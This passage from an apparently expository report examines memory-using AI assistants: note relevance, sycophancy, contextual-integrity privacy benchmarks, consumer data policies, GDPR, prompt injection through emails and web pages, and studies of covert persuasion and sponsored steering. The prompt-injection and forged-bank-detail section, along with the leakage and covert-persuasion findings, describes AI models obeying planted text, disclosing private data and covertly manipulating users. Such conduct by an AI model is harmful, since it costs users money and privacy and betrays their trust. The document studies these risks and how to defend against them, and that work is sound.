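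### What people choose

The benchmarks rely on researchers' ideas of what is appropriate. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used notes about them and the other didn't. The instructions for using the notes varied:

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory (%) | Preferred the one without (%) | No preference (%) |
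|---|---|---|---|
| Use notes only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Use notes where relevant | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Use notes whenever possible | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |

Memory gave no clear advantage under the first two instructions and was a drawback under the third, but the results varied widely between models. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it by 60% to 31%. For each person, the researchers had picked the 15 questions out of 100 on which memory made the most difference, so the results don't measure how often memory helps in general. When ten of the participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they chose the same side 68% of the time.

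Automatic judges favored answers with memory more than people did. Among pairs where people had a strong preference, people chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, a language model acting as judge chose it 67% of the time, and a model built to score answers for training chose it 81% of the time. Developers who rely on such scores will tend to train assistants to bring up personal facts more than users like.

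The 20 people in Entezami and Endres's study liked it when ChatGPT filled in relevant background and saved them effort, but disliked it when details from one task turned up in another. One said of a specific request that kept coming back, "I would just get really annoyed." The 14 participants with saved memories to look through found most of them accurate, but several noticed some that were out of date or came from a one-off conversation. Some participants, including one who said "I want it to feel like a machine," wanted ChatGPT to remember a software project but not to carry personal facts between unrelated chats.

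### Keeping the useful notes and dropping the rest

Project-scoped memory keeps notes inside the project they came from. A preference for hotels near the venue would stay with work trips, and the need for a cot would stay with family holidays. The model then doesn't have to judge which notes are relevant to each request. This also addresses a problem that *Why Bother Me Again?* found, in which preferences from one setting are applied in another. But some facts, such as a severe allergy, matter on both work trips and holidays, so the user needs a way to mark a note as general.

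A relevance gate checks each note before it reaches the model. The simplest kind sets a minimum similarity score. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.6, the use of unrelated notes fell from 50% to zero and flattery from 88% to 14%, but the models missed useful notes in 97% of cases instead of 20%. When a language model chose the notes instead, the use of unrelated notes fell only to 31%, but missed notes rose only from 19% to 27%. The rate of flattery barely changed, presumably because a user's opinion on a subject is relevant to a question about it.

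Zhang and colleagues trained a small network called MemGate to choose notes better. For each request, it reduces the weight of the parts of a note's vector that make the note look misleadingly similar to the request, then reranks the notes. With OpenClaw and GPT-4o-mini, the use of unrelated notes fell from 27.0% to 3.5%, and a recall score rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. However, the recall test uses direct questions about stored facts, and the diary study showed that answering direct questions is a different skill from using a memory in conversation.

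For flattery, the remedy has to change how the model uses a note it already has. Feng and colleagues have the model reason about why the user phrased the request as they did, much as Grice's hearer does:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

Suppose the fan of strong rhythms is equally likely to want lively or calm music on a given evening. They might ask for "music to help me sleep" one time in two when they want calm music, but only one time in 50 when they want lively music. The request then makes calm music 96% likely, despite the note about strong rhythms. This method improved models' reading of intent by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of the bad answers the researchers had collected from a commercial assistant. The second figure doesn't show how many good answers the method might have spoiled. For opinions, Pulipaka and colleagues found that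 it could help to prompt the model to sort notes by relevance and never treat a user's beliefs as facts.

Dates would help with lapsed preferences, but giving every preference the same expiry date would also discard the majority that last. Jiang and colleagues recommend that notes record how recent the evidence is, any contrary evidence, and when to stop using the note. The note "Planning a cruise" could expire on the day the ship sails. "Stays near King's Cross" has no natural end, so the system would do better to record the last stay and any later booking elsewhere.

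An assistant can't be sure from an old note with no end date that a preference still holds. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that it has lapsed. If the room is refundable and the user would notice a mistake and could rebook at a cost of 2, confirming the preference is worth only 0.2, so the assistant should book and say which habit it relied on. If the room is non-refundable, confirming is worth 5, so the assistant should ask first: "You last stayed near King's Cross in March of last year. There again, or somewhere else?" The reply also updates the note's date, so the assistant may not have to ask on the next trip.

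## When does inference intrude on privacy?

The assistant has to read the user's booking history before it can ask whether they still stay near King's Cross, and most users would expect it to. Reading their calendar is more sensitive. Suppose the assistant checks the calendar for the conference dates and sees "Oncology, University College Hospital, 10:15" on the morning after the conference ends. The user will probably want an extra night, but the same entry could also reveal something they haven't told their family.

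It can intrude on the user's privacy in four ways:

- Reading: it opens the whole entry, although it needed only the conference dates.
- Deriving: it concludes that the user may have cancer, which nobody wrote in the calendar.
- Storing: it saves "has hospital treatment in London" for future trips.
- Revealing or acting: it asks the hotel for a late checkout "because of a hospital visit", or charges a third night to the employer, whose finance department then wants to know why.

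A user may be glad that the assistant noticed the appointment and still not want the hotel to know about it. The assistant's inference may also be wrong. If the user is taking their mother to the hospital, the assistant has stored false information about the user and exposed the mother's hospital visit.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a way to judge such cases in her 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* and developed it in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. She argued that people share personal facts all the time, and object when those facts are passed on in ways that break the norms of the setting where they shared them. In her view, privacy is therefore neither secrecy nor complete control over information. For example, patients tell doctors about symptoms they would never mention to an employer.

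In the book's version of the theory, a norm has five parameters: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes. Nissenbaum calls these terms the transmission principle. Examples are "in confidence", "with the subject's consent" and "because the law requires it". Changing any one of the five parameters can turn an acceptable flow of information into a violation.

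In the hospital example, the user is the subject throughout:

| Sender | Recipient | Type of information | Terms | Does it fit the norms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | User | Department and time | Medical confidence | Yes |
| User's calendar | Assistant | The whole entry | To book a hotel | Doubtful, since the conference dates would have been enough |
| Assistant | The provider's memory store | A suspected illness | Kept for later use | No, unless the user agreed |
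| Assistant | Hotel | The hospital visit | To get a late checkout | No, since the hotel needs only the checkout time |
| Assistant | Employer | An unexplained third night | To claim expenses | Depends on who should pay for the night |

The second row depends on whether an assistant counts as a recipient. Using a program that runs on the user's phone and keeps nothing is much like searching one's own diary. But if the provider keeps the text and its staff review a sample, the user has in effect shown the entry to strangers.

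Critics have objected that a theory based on existing norms will condemn anything new. Nissenbaum answers that a breach of the norms counts against a practice, but that we must then ask whether the new flow of information serves the people affected, and the purposes of the setting, better than the old one did. An assistant that reminds a patient to stay in town for treatment might pass that test. An assistant that tells the hotel about the appointment would not, because the hotel can offer a late checkout without knowing the reason.

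### What ordinary text and photos give away

A calendar entry that names a hospital department reveals something personal almost directly, but models can also infer personal facts from material that seems harmless. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues asked language models to infer eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. One example mentions waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. Melbourne is known for this unusual traffic manoeuvre, so the writer probably lives there.

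GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the right answer was among its top three guesses about 95% of the time. The answers counted as correct came from human annotators who had studied the same profiles, so these figures measure how closely the model matched careful readers, who may sometimes have been wrong. The model also cost roughly a hundredth as much as the annotators and took a 240th of the time. This is more worrying than its accuracy, because an assistant could profile every correspondent in a mailbox, while a determined person could already profile a single stranger.

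Models can also infer private facts from photos. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) used pictures in which the clues didn't come from visible people. The best model inferred facts about the pictures' owners with up to 77.6% accuracy, and more capable models generally did better. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on 50 photos of people in real surroundings. In 60% of cases, o3 placed the photo within a mile of where it was taken, using clues such as street layout and front garden design. All these models are old, and current ones are probably better at this.

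An assistant connected to a social network can infer preferences from even less. Jiang and colleagues built the profiles for their 2026 benchmark from records in which only about 5% of the signals were explicit, such as likes and comments. The rest were implicit, such as lingering on a video or scrolling past it. GPT-5.5 proposed up to three preferences for each useful event, and the researchers kept those that other events supported. An explicit event counted as one point and an implicit event as half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit, so establishing one from implicit evidence took about 100 events.

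Passing interests needed only three points, because they have less time to leave traces. But the researchers' examples of passing interests include medical consultations as well as trips and purchases. A system with this rule would therefore require the least evidence for some of the most sensitive conclusions. A stricter rule would prevent some wrong conclusions, though it wouldn't make the correct ones any less intrusive. (The benchmark can't show whether scrolling reveals race or sexual orientation, because the researchers assigned those to the users at random.)

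Jiang and colleagues treat revealing a sensitive inference as a form of over-personalization, but revealing is only the last of the four acts. If an assistant infers that the user is ill and doesn't mention it, the conclusion may still be in its memory, where it can influence later answers.

### Do agents keep information where it belongs?

Several benchmarks use contextual integrity to test whether agents disclose too much. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with norms written in Nissenbaum's terms. It expands each norm into a short story, then into a record of an agent's work that stops just before the agent must write an email or a post. By then, the agent has seen both the information it needs and information it should not share. Models were much better at answering questions about whether sharing was acceptable than at withholding the information when they wrote the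 message. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 25.7% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 38.7%.

*AgentDAM*, from 2025, applies a stricter standard to agents that operate websites. An agent may use a sensitive detail only if the task can't be done without it, so it shouldn't tell the hotel about the hospital even if the user wouldn't much mind. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models often used details they didn't need, and a prompt that explained the rule reduced the leaks. As in *PrivacyLens*, watching agents work was a more realistic test than asking them about privacy.

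Stored memories make the problem harder, because the same fact can be essential to one task and improper in another. *CIMemories*, also from 2025, gives a model more than 100 facts about an invented user and a series of tasks, such as writing to a doctor or a landlord. The worst of the leading models disclosed up to 69% of facts improperly. GPT-5's rate was 0.1% with a single task, but it rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. The model leaked different facts on different runs of the same prompt, so one run without a leak is weak evidence of how it will behave over long use.

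Models with fewer violations in *CIMemories* were often less useful, because they also withheld facts that the task required. Telling a model to be careful about privacy didn't solve this, since models tended to share either everything or nothing. Similarly, a warning made many agents in the flight-reservation tests stop acting even when only one reservation matched. A low leak rate therefore has to be read alongside the share of necessary facts the model passed on.

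Training seems to work better than warnings. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, from 2025, trained models to reason about what a task required before writing, and rewarded them for including the right facts and leaving out the others. With only about 700 invented examples, the method substantially reduced improper disclosure without making the models worse at their tasks, and the improvement carried over to *PrivacyLens*. But *Leaky Thoughts*, also from 2025, found that models given more room to reason were more careful in their final answers and repeated more private data in their reasoning. An app that displays or logs that reasoning still leaks the user's data.

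Another approach is to keep unnecessary data away from the agent. *AirGapAgent*, from 2024, puts a filter between the user's records and the model that deals with outsiders. The filter passes on only what the task requires. In the London example, the booking model would receive the guest's name, the nights and the payment details. It couldn't mention the hospital to the hotel because it wouldn't have that information. The weakness is that the filter has to predict what will matter, so it might also withhold the reason for booking a third night.

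### When a question is more private than a lookup

A lookup spares the user a question, but it isn't free if it exposes things the assistant had no need to see. Suppose the calendar shows which conference the user means in 70% of cases, and a question is a loss of 1 to the user. Let r be the loss from having the assistant read the calendar. If it looks first and asks only when the calendar doesn't help, the expected loss is

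r + 0.3 × 1

Asking straight away has a loss of 1, so the lookup is better only if r is below 0.7. For a calendar full of work meetings, r may be close to zero. A user with weekly hospital appointments may put r well above 0.7 and prefer to be asked.

How much private information the assistant sees depends partly on the tool. A calendar search that returns only entries containing the word "conference" would not show a hospital appointment. If the assistant only needs to know whether the user is free on Friday, the tool can return "busy" without the entry's title. But a narrow search can miss a conference that the user labelled "London thing", so the assistant will sometimes have to ask for permission to look further.

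Questions can also intrude on privacy. An assistant that asks "Shall I add a night for your oncology appointment?" is being honest that it has read the entry, but a colleague may be looking at the screen, or a voice assistant might ask it aloud in a shared car. The assistant can settle the booking by asking "Do you want to leave on Thursday or Friday?", which doesn't mention the reason or ask for one.

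An open question may lead the user to disclose more than the assistant needs. A user booking a room who is asked about special requirements might describe a diagnosis when "a room near the lift" would be enough, and that answer can be kept after the task is done. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that, when its memory feature is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalize later answers. The assistant should ask about the choice it has to make, such as the type of room, and let the user decide whether to explain why.

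The assistant should also be careful about where it explains its assumptions. If it assumes which nights the user needs, it should tell them which nights it booked and why. But if it puts the reason in a confirmation email that the user then forwards to their employer, the employer will learn it too.

### People who never agreed

A mailbox also contains other people's private information. A sister may have written about a pregnancy, and a friend about losing a job. The user can agree to let an assistant read these messages, but the people they concern haven't agreed, and most of them will never know that the assistant read them.

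Google advertises Personal Intelligence, a feature that draws on connected Google apps, as offering insights about "your relationships, and people in your world". In its notice for Europe, Google gives the example of a user who wants a summary of an email from a named contact. Google says it responds by processing personal data about others that the user has given to Gemini, and it relies on legitimate interests, a legal ground that doesn't require anyone's consent. It tells users to get permission before recording people in a live conversation or using their faces or voices, but asking every past correspondent for permission to search a mailbox would be impractical.

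Contextual integrity is more workable than universal consent. People who send an email expect the recipient to read it, search for it later and act on it. If the user's sister writes that she will be in London that week, the assistant can reasonably suggest booking a room near her. The assistant would break the terms on which she wrote if it added "sister is pregnant" to a profile, or mentioned the pregnancy while helping the user write to their parents.

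Clarifying questions don't solve this problem, because the assistant can ask only the user, whose answer can't show whether the sister would object. A calculation that counts only the user's losses would also omit hers, just as it would omit the employer's money and the other Sophia Silva's flight. The assistant can reduce such losses by using a third party's information only for the task at hand and not keeping it afterwards.

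### What consumer assistants can read

By late 2026, the largest technology companies were offering assistants with access to much of a user's private life. Apple announced a new version of Siri in June, for release in the autumn. In Apple's demonstration, Siri planned a party for a football match by searching the user's messages for a mention of coconut cookies and drafting an invitation that included the recipe. Sullivan (2026) points out in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that such tasks require access to mail, photos, messages and the calendar, which Apple had spent years walling off.

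Apple protects privacy mainly by limiting what it stores. Apple says that requests too complex for the phone go to servers that keep no user data and that outside researchers can inspect. The cloud models are refined from Google's Gemini, and some of the processing was reportedly going to move to Google's data centres. Sullivan notes that users largely have to take Apple's word for that arrangement until the company opens it to inspection. Even if Apple keeps all its promises, Siri could still put the wrong message into an invitation.

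In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its other services, such as Facebook and Instagram. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or sexual orientation for ads, and it left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at first.

Google lets users connect Gmail and Photos to Gemini, its assistant, and separately to Search. *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) announced in March that Google was extending the feature in the US across Gemini, the Chrome browser and AI Mode, the conversational part of Search. According to a Google help page, connecting an app for Search opens it to all Search services, including Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels and Translate. Google says it trains AI models on summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from the inbox, but not directly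 on the inbox itself. The summary of a short email may be the whole email. Human reviewers also see a sample of this material, after Google has taken steps such as separating it from the user's account.

Google says Gemini also shares information with other services and third parties when a task requires it, and that this may include things the user considers sensitive. It warns that Gemini can make mistakes, such as sharing data with third parties unexpectedly, and tells users to supervise it closely. The rule for phone calls is stricter, since Gemini confirms with the user what it plans to share before it calls a restaurant to book a table. The same check would suit a hotel booking form, where the list of details is short and the user could remove the hospital visit.

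### Google's October change

Until 16 October 2026, Google's privacy policy stated without exception that the company didn't show personalized ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. The new version adds an exception for users who let other Google services use that content, if those services show personalized ads (Ghedin, 2026, *Blink and you missed it*). People who haven't connected these apps to other services are unaffected.

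Google's privacy policy gives the example of a user who asks Search about a recent hotel booking, and Search takes the details from an email to suggest things to do nearby. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026) compares the old and new versions of the policy with each other and with Google's help page. On that page, Google says it won't base ads directly on the inbox or photo library. It also says that Search may refer to summaries, excerpts and inferences from them, and adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads". So in the hotel example, Google won't base an ad on the email itself but may base one on what Search derived from it.

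Google also says that advertisers can't see the inbox and that it doesn't personalize ads by sensitive categories such as health. An oncology appointment therefore shouldn't lead to ads for cancer treatment. But a hotel booking is ordinary travel information, even if the user chose the hotel because it is next to the hospital, so Google's rules would seem to allow ads for nearby restaurants.

Google's main defence is that connecting the apps is optional. That defence is weaker for people who connected them before 16 October, while the policy still ruled out ads of this kind. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* cites a report in *The Verge* that these users may now see such ads too. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, observes that someone may be happy for Google to use an email to answer a question but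 not to choose ads. In Nissenbaum's framework, this is a change in the terms on which Google receives the information, even though the recipient is the same.

Before the change, Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the journalist Newman it was unacceptable that ordinary users were so unsure how the new AI features might link their emails to Google's ad system. The rules still differ between products. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will say so clearly if that changes. So Google may use a question about the same hotel booking for ads if the user types it into Search, but not if they ask Gemini.

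A user can disconnect Gmail in the account settings, but Sood notes that what Search has already saved may remain in the user's history, even after they delete the original email. Gemini keeps saved activity for 18 months by default, and chats that human reviewers have seen can stay for up to three years even if the user deletes them. The user can stop Gemini from saving activity, but then it can't use Gmail. Someone who wants Gemini to help find a hotel confirmation in Gmail therefore has to let Google keep a record of the conversation and use it to improve its services.

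### What data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has rules corresponding to each of the four acts. Under purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the company must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. Suggesting restaurants near a booked hotel is close to the user's purpose in connecting their email. Advertising is further from that purpose and would usually need its own legal basis.

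Data minimization means that a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. In 2024, in privacy campaigner Max Schrems's case against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a social network can't target advertising using all the personal data it has gathered, without limits on time or type of data. For the London booking, a calendar tool that returns only dates fits this principle better than one that returns every entry.

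The GDPR gives special protection to data revealing health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has extended this protection to inferences. In 2022, it considered a Lithuanian law under which the authorities published officials' declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that the special rules applied because a partner's name can indirectly reveal an official's sexual orientation.

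The inference doesn't have to be certain, either. In a 2024 case about a pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon, the court treated customers' orders as health data even though some customers might have been buying for someone else. By the same reasoning, the oncology entry is probably health data whether the patient is the user or their mother. Under a 2023 ruling against Meta, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them, the special rules apply to the whole set. That ruling could matter even more for assistants, because almost any mailbox contains at least one message about someone's health.

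Third parties have these rights too. The GDPR exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household reasons, so it doesn't apply to a user who searches their own mail, but it does apply to the company that provides the tools. Google relies on legitimate interests, which can justify processing a contact's travel dates if they outweigh the contact's own interests. They aren't enough by themselves to justify processing information about the sister's pregnancy, because they aren't among the exceptions for health data. It is unclear how a provider can lawfully summarise an email that contains such information.

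Other laws give users different kinds of control. California treats inferences used to build a consumer's profile as personal information, so people can ask to see them. Taiwan's law requires a company that uses personal data for marketing to stop once the person objects, and mainland China's requires automated marketing to include an untargeted option or an easy way to refuse, as *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* describes. None of these rules was written for assistants that use email to target ads, and a right to refuse is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the system has inferred.

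In Europe, the law sometimes requires asking the user. An assistant that infers a user's favourite hotel can weigh the harm of a mistake against the bother of a question. But if it infers that the user has an illness, even if it is 95% sure, its provider needs the user's explicit consent before storing or using that conclusion, unless another exception applies.

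## How can context be used to manipulate the assistant or the user?

An assistant that can read a user's mail can also read what strangers send them. If a message that seems to come from the user's hotel gives new bank details for deposits, and the assistant acts on it, the user's money may go to a thief. The assistant's provider could also use context to manipulate the user. For example, if the assistant has recorded that someone books late at night and rarely compares prices, the provider could use this to sell them a more expensive room.

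### Why readiness to infer creates exposure

An attacker can use a prompt injection to plant an instruction, such as an order to forward the user's mail, or a false record to plant a supposed fact, such as a new account number, for the assistant to act on. An assistant that used only what the user typed would be hard to deceive in these ways, but it couldn't look up which hotel the user usually books. Reading more sources gives attackers more places to put text, and Anthropic points out that each extra tool increases the damage an attacker can do after getting in. Browsing is especially exposed to attack. Anthropic warns that any page, embedded document or advertisement may carry instructions, and that the agent can click buttons, fill in forms and download files.

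False records can also keep the assistant from asking the user. In the earlier example of a refundable room, an answer from the user was worth 3. If forged booking confirmations raise the assistant's confidence from 80% to 99%, the computed value drops to 0.15, and the assistant books without asking the user, who could have exposed the forgery. The value-of-information rule treats mistakes as accidents, so it doesn't account for an attacker who can choose when a mistake will do the most harm.

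### Evidence, not instructions

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, how an assistant should handle a planted instruction depends on its source. Developers and users have authority over the assistant, but quoted text, attached files, images and tool results have none by default. The assistant should treat a command in an email as information about the email, which may be a reason to distrust the sender, and should not obey it merely because the email contains it.

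A user can lend authority to a document, sometimes without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant for a new feature normally wants it to follow the instruction files in the project. OpenAI trusts such a file more than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page not at all. It distinguishes four cases, which would look like this in the London example:

| What the assistant finds | London example | What it should do |
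|---|---|---|
| An instruction clearly unrelated to the task | A hotel's page orders AI models to send it the visitor's contacts | Ignore it |
| One the user clearly intends, with low risk | The organiser's page asks delegates to enter a discount code | Follow it |
| One the user may intend, with serious side effects | A "travel desk" email asks for deposits to go to a new account | Ask first |
| Anything else | The programme advises delegates to arrive by noon | Make a best guess and state it prominently |

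Two of OpenAI's examples show when an assistant should ask the user about a suspicious instruction. In one, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The last line tells the assistant to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary and not search the mail, but it should ask about the line because it is part of the user's own message and the user could conceivably have meant it. In the other example, the user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but someone has altered the page to tell staff to switch off two-factor authentication. The user did delegate authority to that page, but the instruction defeats the purpose of the request, so the assistant should check. The assistant doesn't need to ask about an order on an unrelated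 web page, because then any website could interrupt the user at will.

Ignoring commands doesn't protect against the false bank details, because they contain no command. The assistant has to weigh them as evidence and consider who could have written them. Suppose one hotel in 100 changes its account before a given stay and emails its guests, and one guest in 100 receives a forged version of that email. The message is then about as likely to be forged as genuine. Nine old booking confirmations don't help the assistant tell which it is, because they would be in the mailbox either way. A second email doesn't help either, because a thief could easily send two. The assistant needs a source that the thief probably can't alter, such as the hotel's own website or the phone number on an old invoice.

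### What the user needs to see before confirming

The assistant might instead ask, "The hotel has changed its bank details. Shall I pay the deposit into the new account?" The user will probably say yes whether or not the message is genuine, because the question presents the message's claim as fact. A yes that the user would give either way is no evidence that the message is genuine.

A better version would be: "An email from an address that hasn't contacted you before gives new bank details for your hotel. The hotel's website doesn't mention a change. I haven't paid the £180 deposit. Do you want to ring the hotel?" This gives the user the source of the claim, the reason to doubt it and the sum at risk.

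Software often gives users too little information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of the 290 reports it examined partly to weaknesses in user review. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found that participants could describe paying less attention to an agent's work but might not notice it happening.

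TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends human approval for payments and data exports, along with a software check of every tool call against what the user is authorised to do. Persuasive wording can't affect the software check. If the assistant can pay only accounts already on file, the forged email fails even when both the assistant and the user believe it.

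### How well current models resist

Resistance to planted instructions (prompt injection) has improved quickly. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the previous version. Anthropic says in its own report on the model that resistance to prompt injection improved more than any other area of agent safety.

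If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2% even with no successes. Even a low rate matters when one message can reach millions of mailboxes, and an attack that works on one copy of a model may work on many others.

The setting and the number of attempts also make a large difference. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, now well out of date, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the latter to 57.1%. All these tests measure how often an agent obeys a planted instruction, so a model could pass every one and still treat the false bank details as true.

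### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

Storing a user's beliefs can lead an assistant to flatter them, even if nobody planned it. A provider could also deliberately use the assistant's information about each user to find the arguments most likely to persuade them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and others in which GPT-4, given personal data about its opponents, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than human debaters without such data. That difference combines the effect of the data with the model's skill.

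*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of personalization separately from other persuasion techniques in experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and others also used details such as age, gender and party. Personalization increased the change in opinion by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and no personalization method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

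Smaller studies have conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalization. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and reports that donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A provider that infers a user's traits incorrectly may therefore lose influence.

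*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect, though from a very small experiment. In it, 24 people argued with a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset that secretly measured their heart rate and pupils. They rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it received these readings. Over the whole study, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations when it had the readings and 12 of 46 when it did not.

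The chatbot with the readings was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the data may not explain the whole difference. In a pilot, judges saw replies adapt to emotion almost every time if the model had both the readings and an instruction to use them, but only 3% of the time if it had the readings alone. This suggests that personal data has little effect on a model's replies without an instruction to use it.

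Longer contact doesn't seem to make personalization much more powerful either. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some versions remembered earlier conversations or knew the person's answers to a long questionnaire. People felt no closer to these versions than to one that knew nothing about them, and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from them. They were slightly more likely to accept plausible suggestions from the version with memory, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from the personalized versions. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so the instruction to personalize may itself have put people off.

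### Eight weeks of covert argument

A provider could also influence people gradually over months of ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. At the end of the eight weeks, some people with an ordinary chatbot instead had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

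The covert campaign moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21. The covert campaign's effect was not statistically significant on that measure, though it was just significant on a combined scale of three questions.

One reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to prompt talk about the economy. But people who did receive the arguments moved only about a fifth as far as those in the open conversation. The passages on basic income had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

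We can learn little from these results about the effect of personal data itself. Participants who already used AI could bring notes about themselves from their previous assistant, and the researchers treated those notes the same way in every group. The covert chatbot needed one personal fact, the user's existing opinion, to choose which side to argue. Nobody told it to look for the user's weak points, and no group received the same arguments without personalization. The experiment shows that a familiar chatbot with some knowledge of its users can fail to change their opinions much if it can only make passing remarks, but not what it would achieve with a detailed profile and instructions to exploit it.

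### When the user has come to choose

Covert steering worked far better when people were shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people picked an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Detection accuracy in the table is the average share of the books people named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who saw no bias scored zero.

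| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose one (%) | Detection accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7 | 9.5 |

Everyone in the shop had come to choose something, so the chatbot had a chance to influence a choice in every conversation. People probably also care less about which unfamiliar book they get than about their politics. Booking a hotel is more like choosing a book, so the 1-point result offers little reassurance about assistants that buy things. Salvi and colleagues didn't vary what the model knew about each person, so the experiment shows that a provider can strongly steer purchases, but not how much a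 profile of each person would add to that effect.

### Defaults, omissions and leading questions

A chatbot that listed sponsored books first had only a small effect on what people chose. They chose a sponsored book more often than chance would predict, but not significantly more often than with search results that also put sponsored books near the top. The effect may have been small because people could still look through the other books. An assistant that reserves a hotel for the user removes that protection, because its default choice becomes the purchase unless the user objects, and the user can't ask for a hotel they never saw.

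A provider can also influence the user's choice through the question its assistant asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives the example of two pairs of headphones. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, the rival is much better on another feature, and the two are equal on battery life. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A user who cares a little about comfort but most about the feature the question leaves out truthfully answers "comfort". The assistant then recommends the sponsored pair, even though the rival would suit that user better.

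Li tested whether a one-sided question could steer an assistant's recommendation toward a sponsored product, using 40 cases with simulated users. The assistant chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a one-sided one. The one-sided question made the result worse in 12 cases and better in none. The model that made the final choice didn't know which product had a sponsor. Another model checked 20 of the recommendations and found them all consistent with the user's answers, so an auditor who looked only at answers and recommendations would have missed the problem.

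The one-sided questions came from explicit instructions to leave out the rival's strength. When Li told the model only that the platform would profit from one product, the model's choices didn't change. The study therefore shows how such steering could work, but not that any shopping assistant does it.

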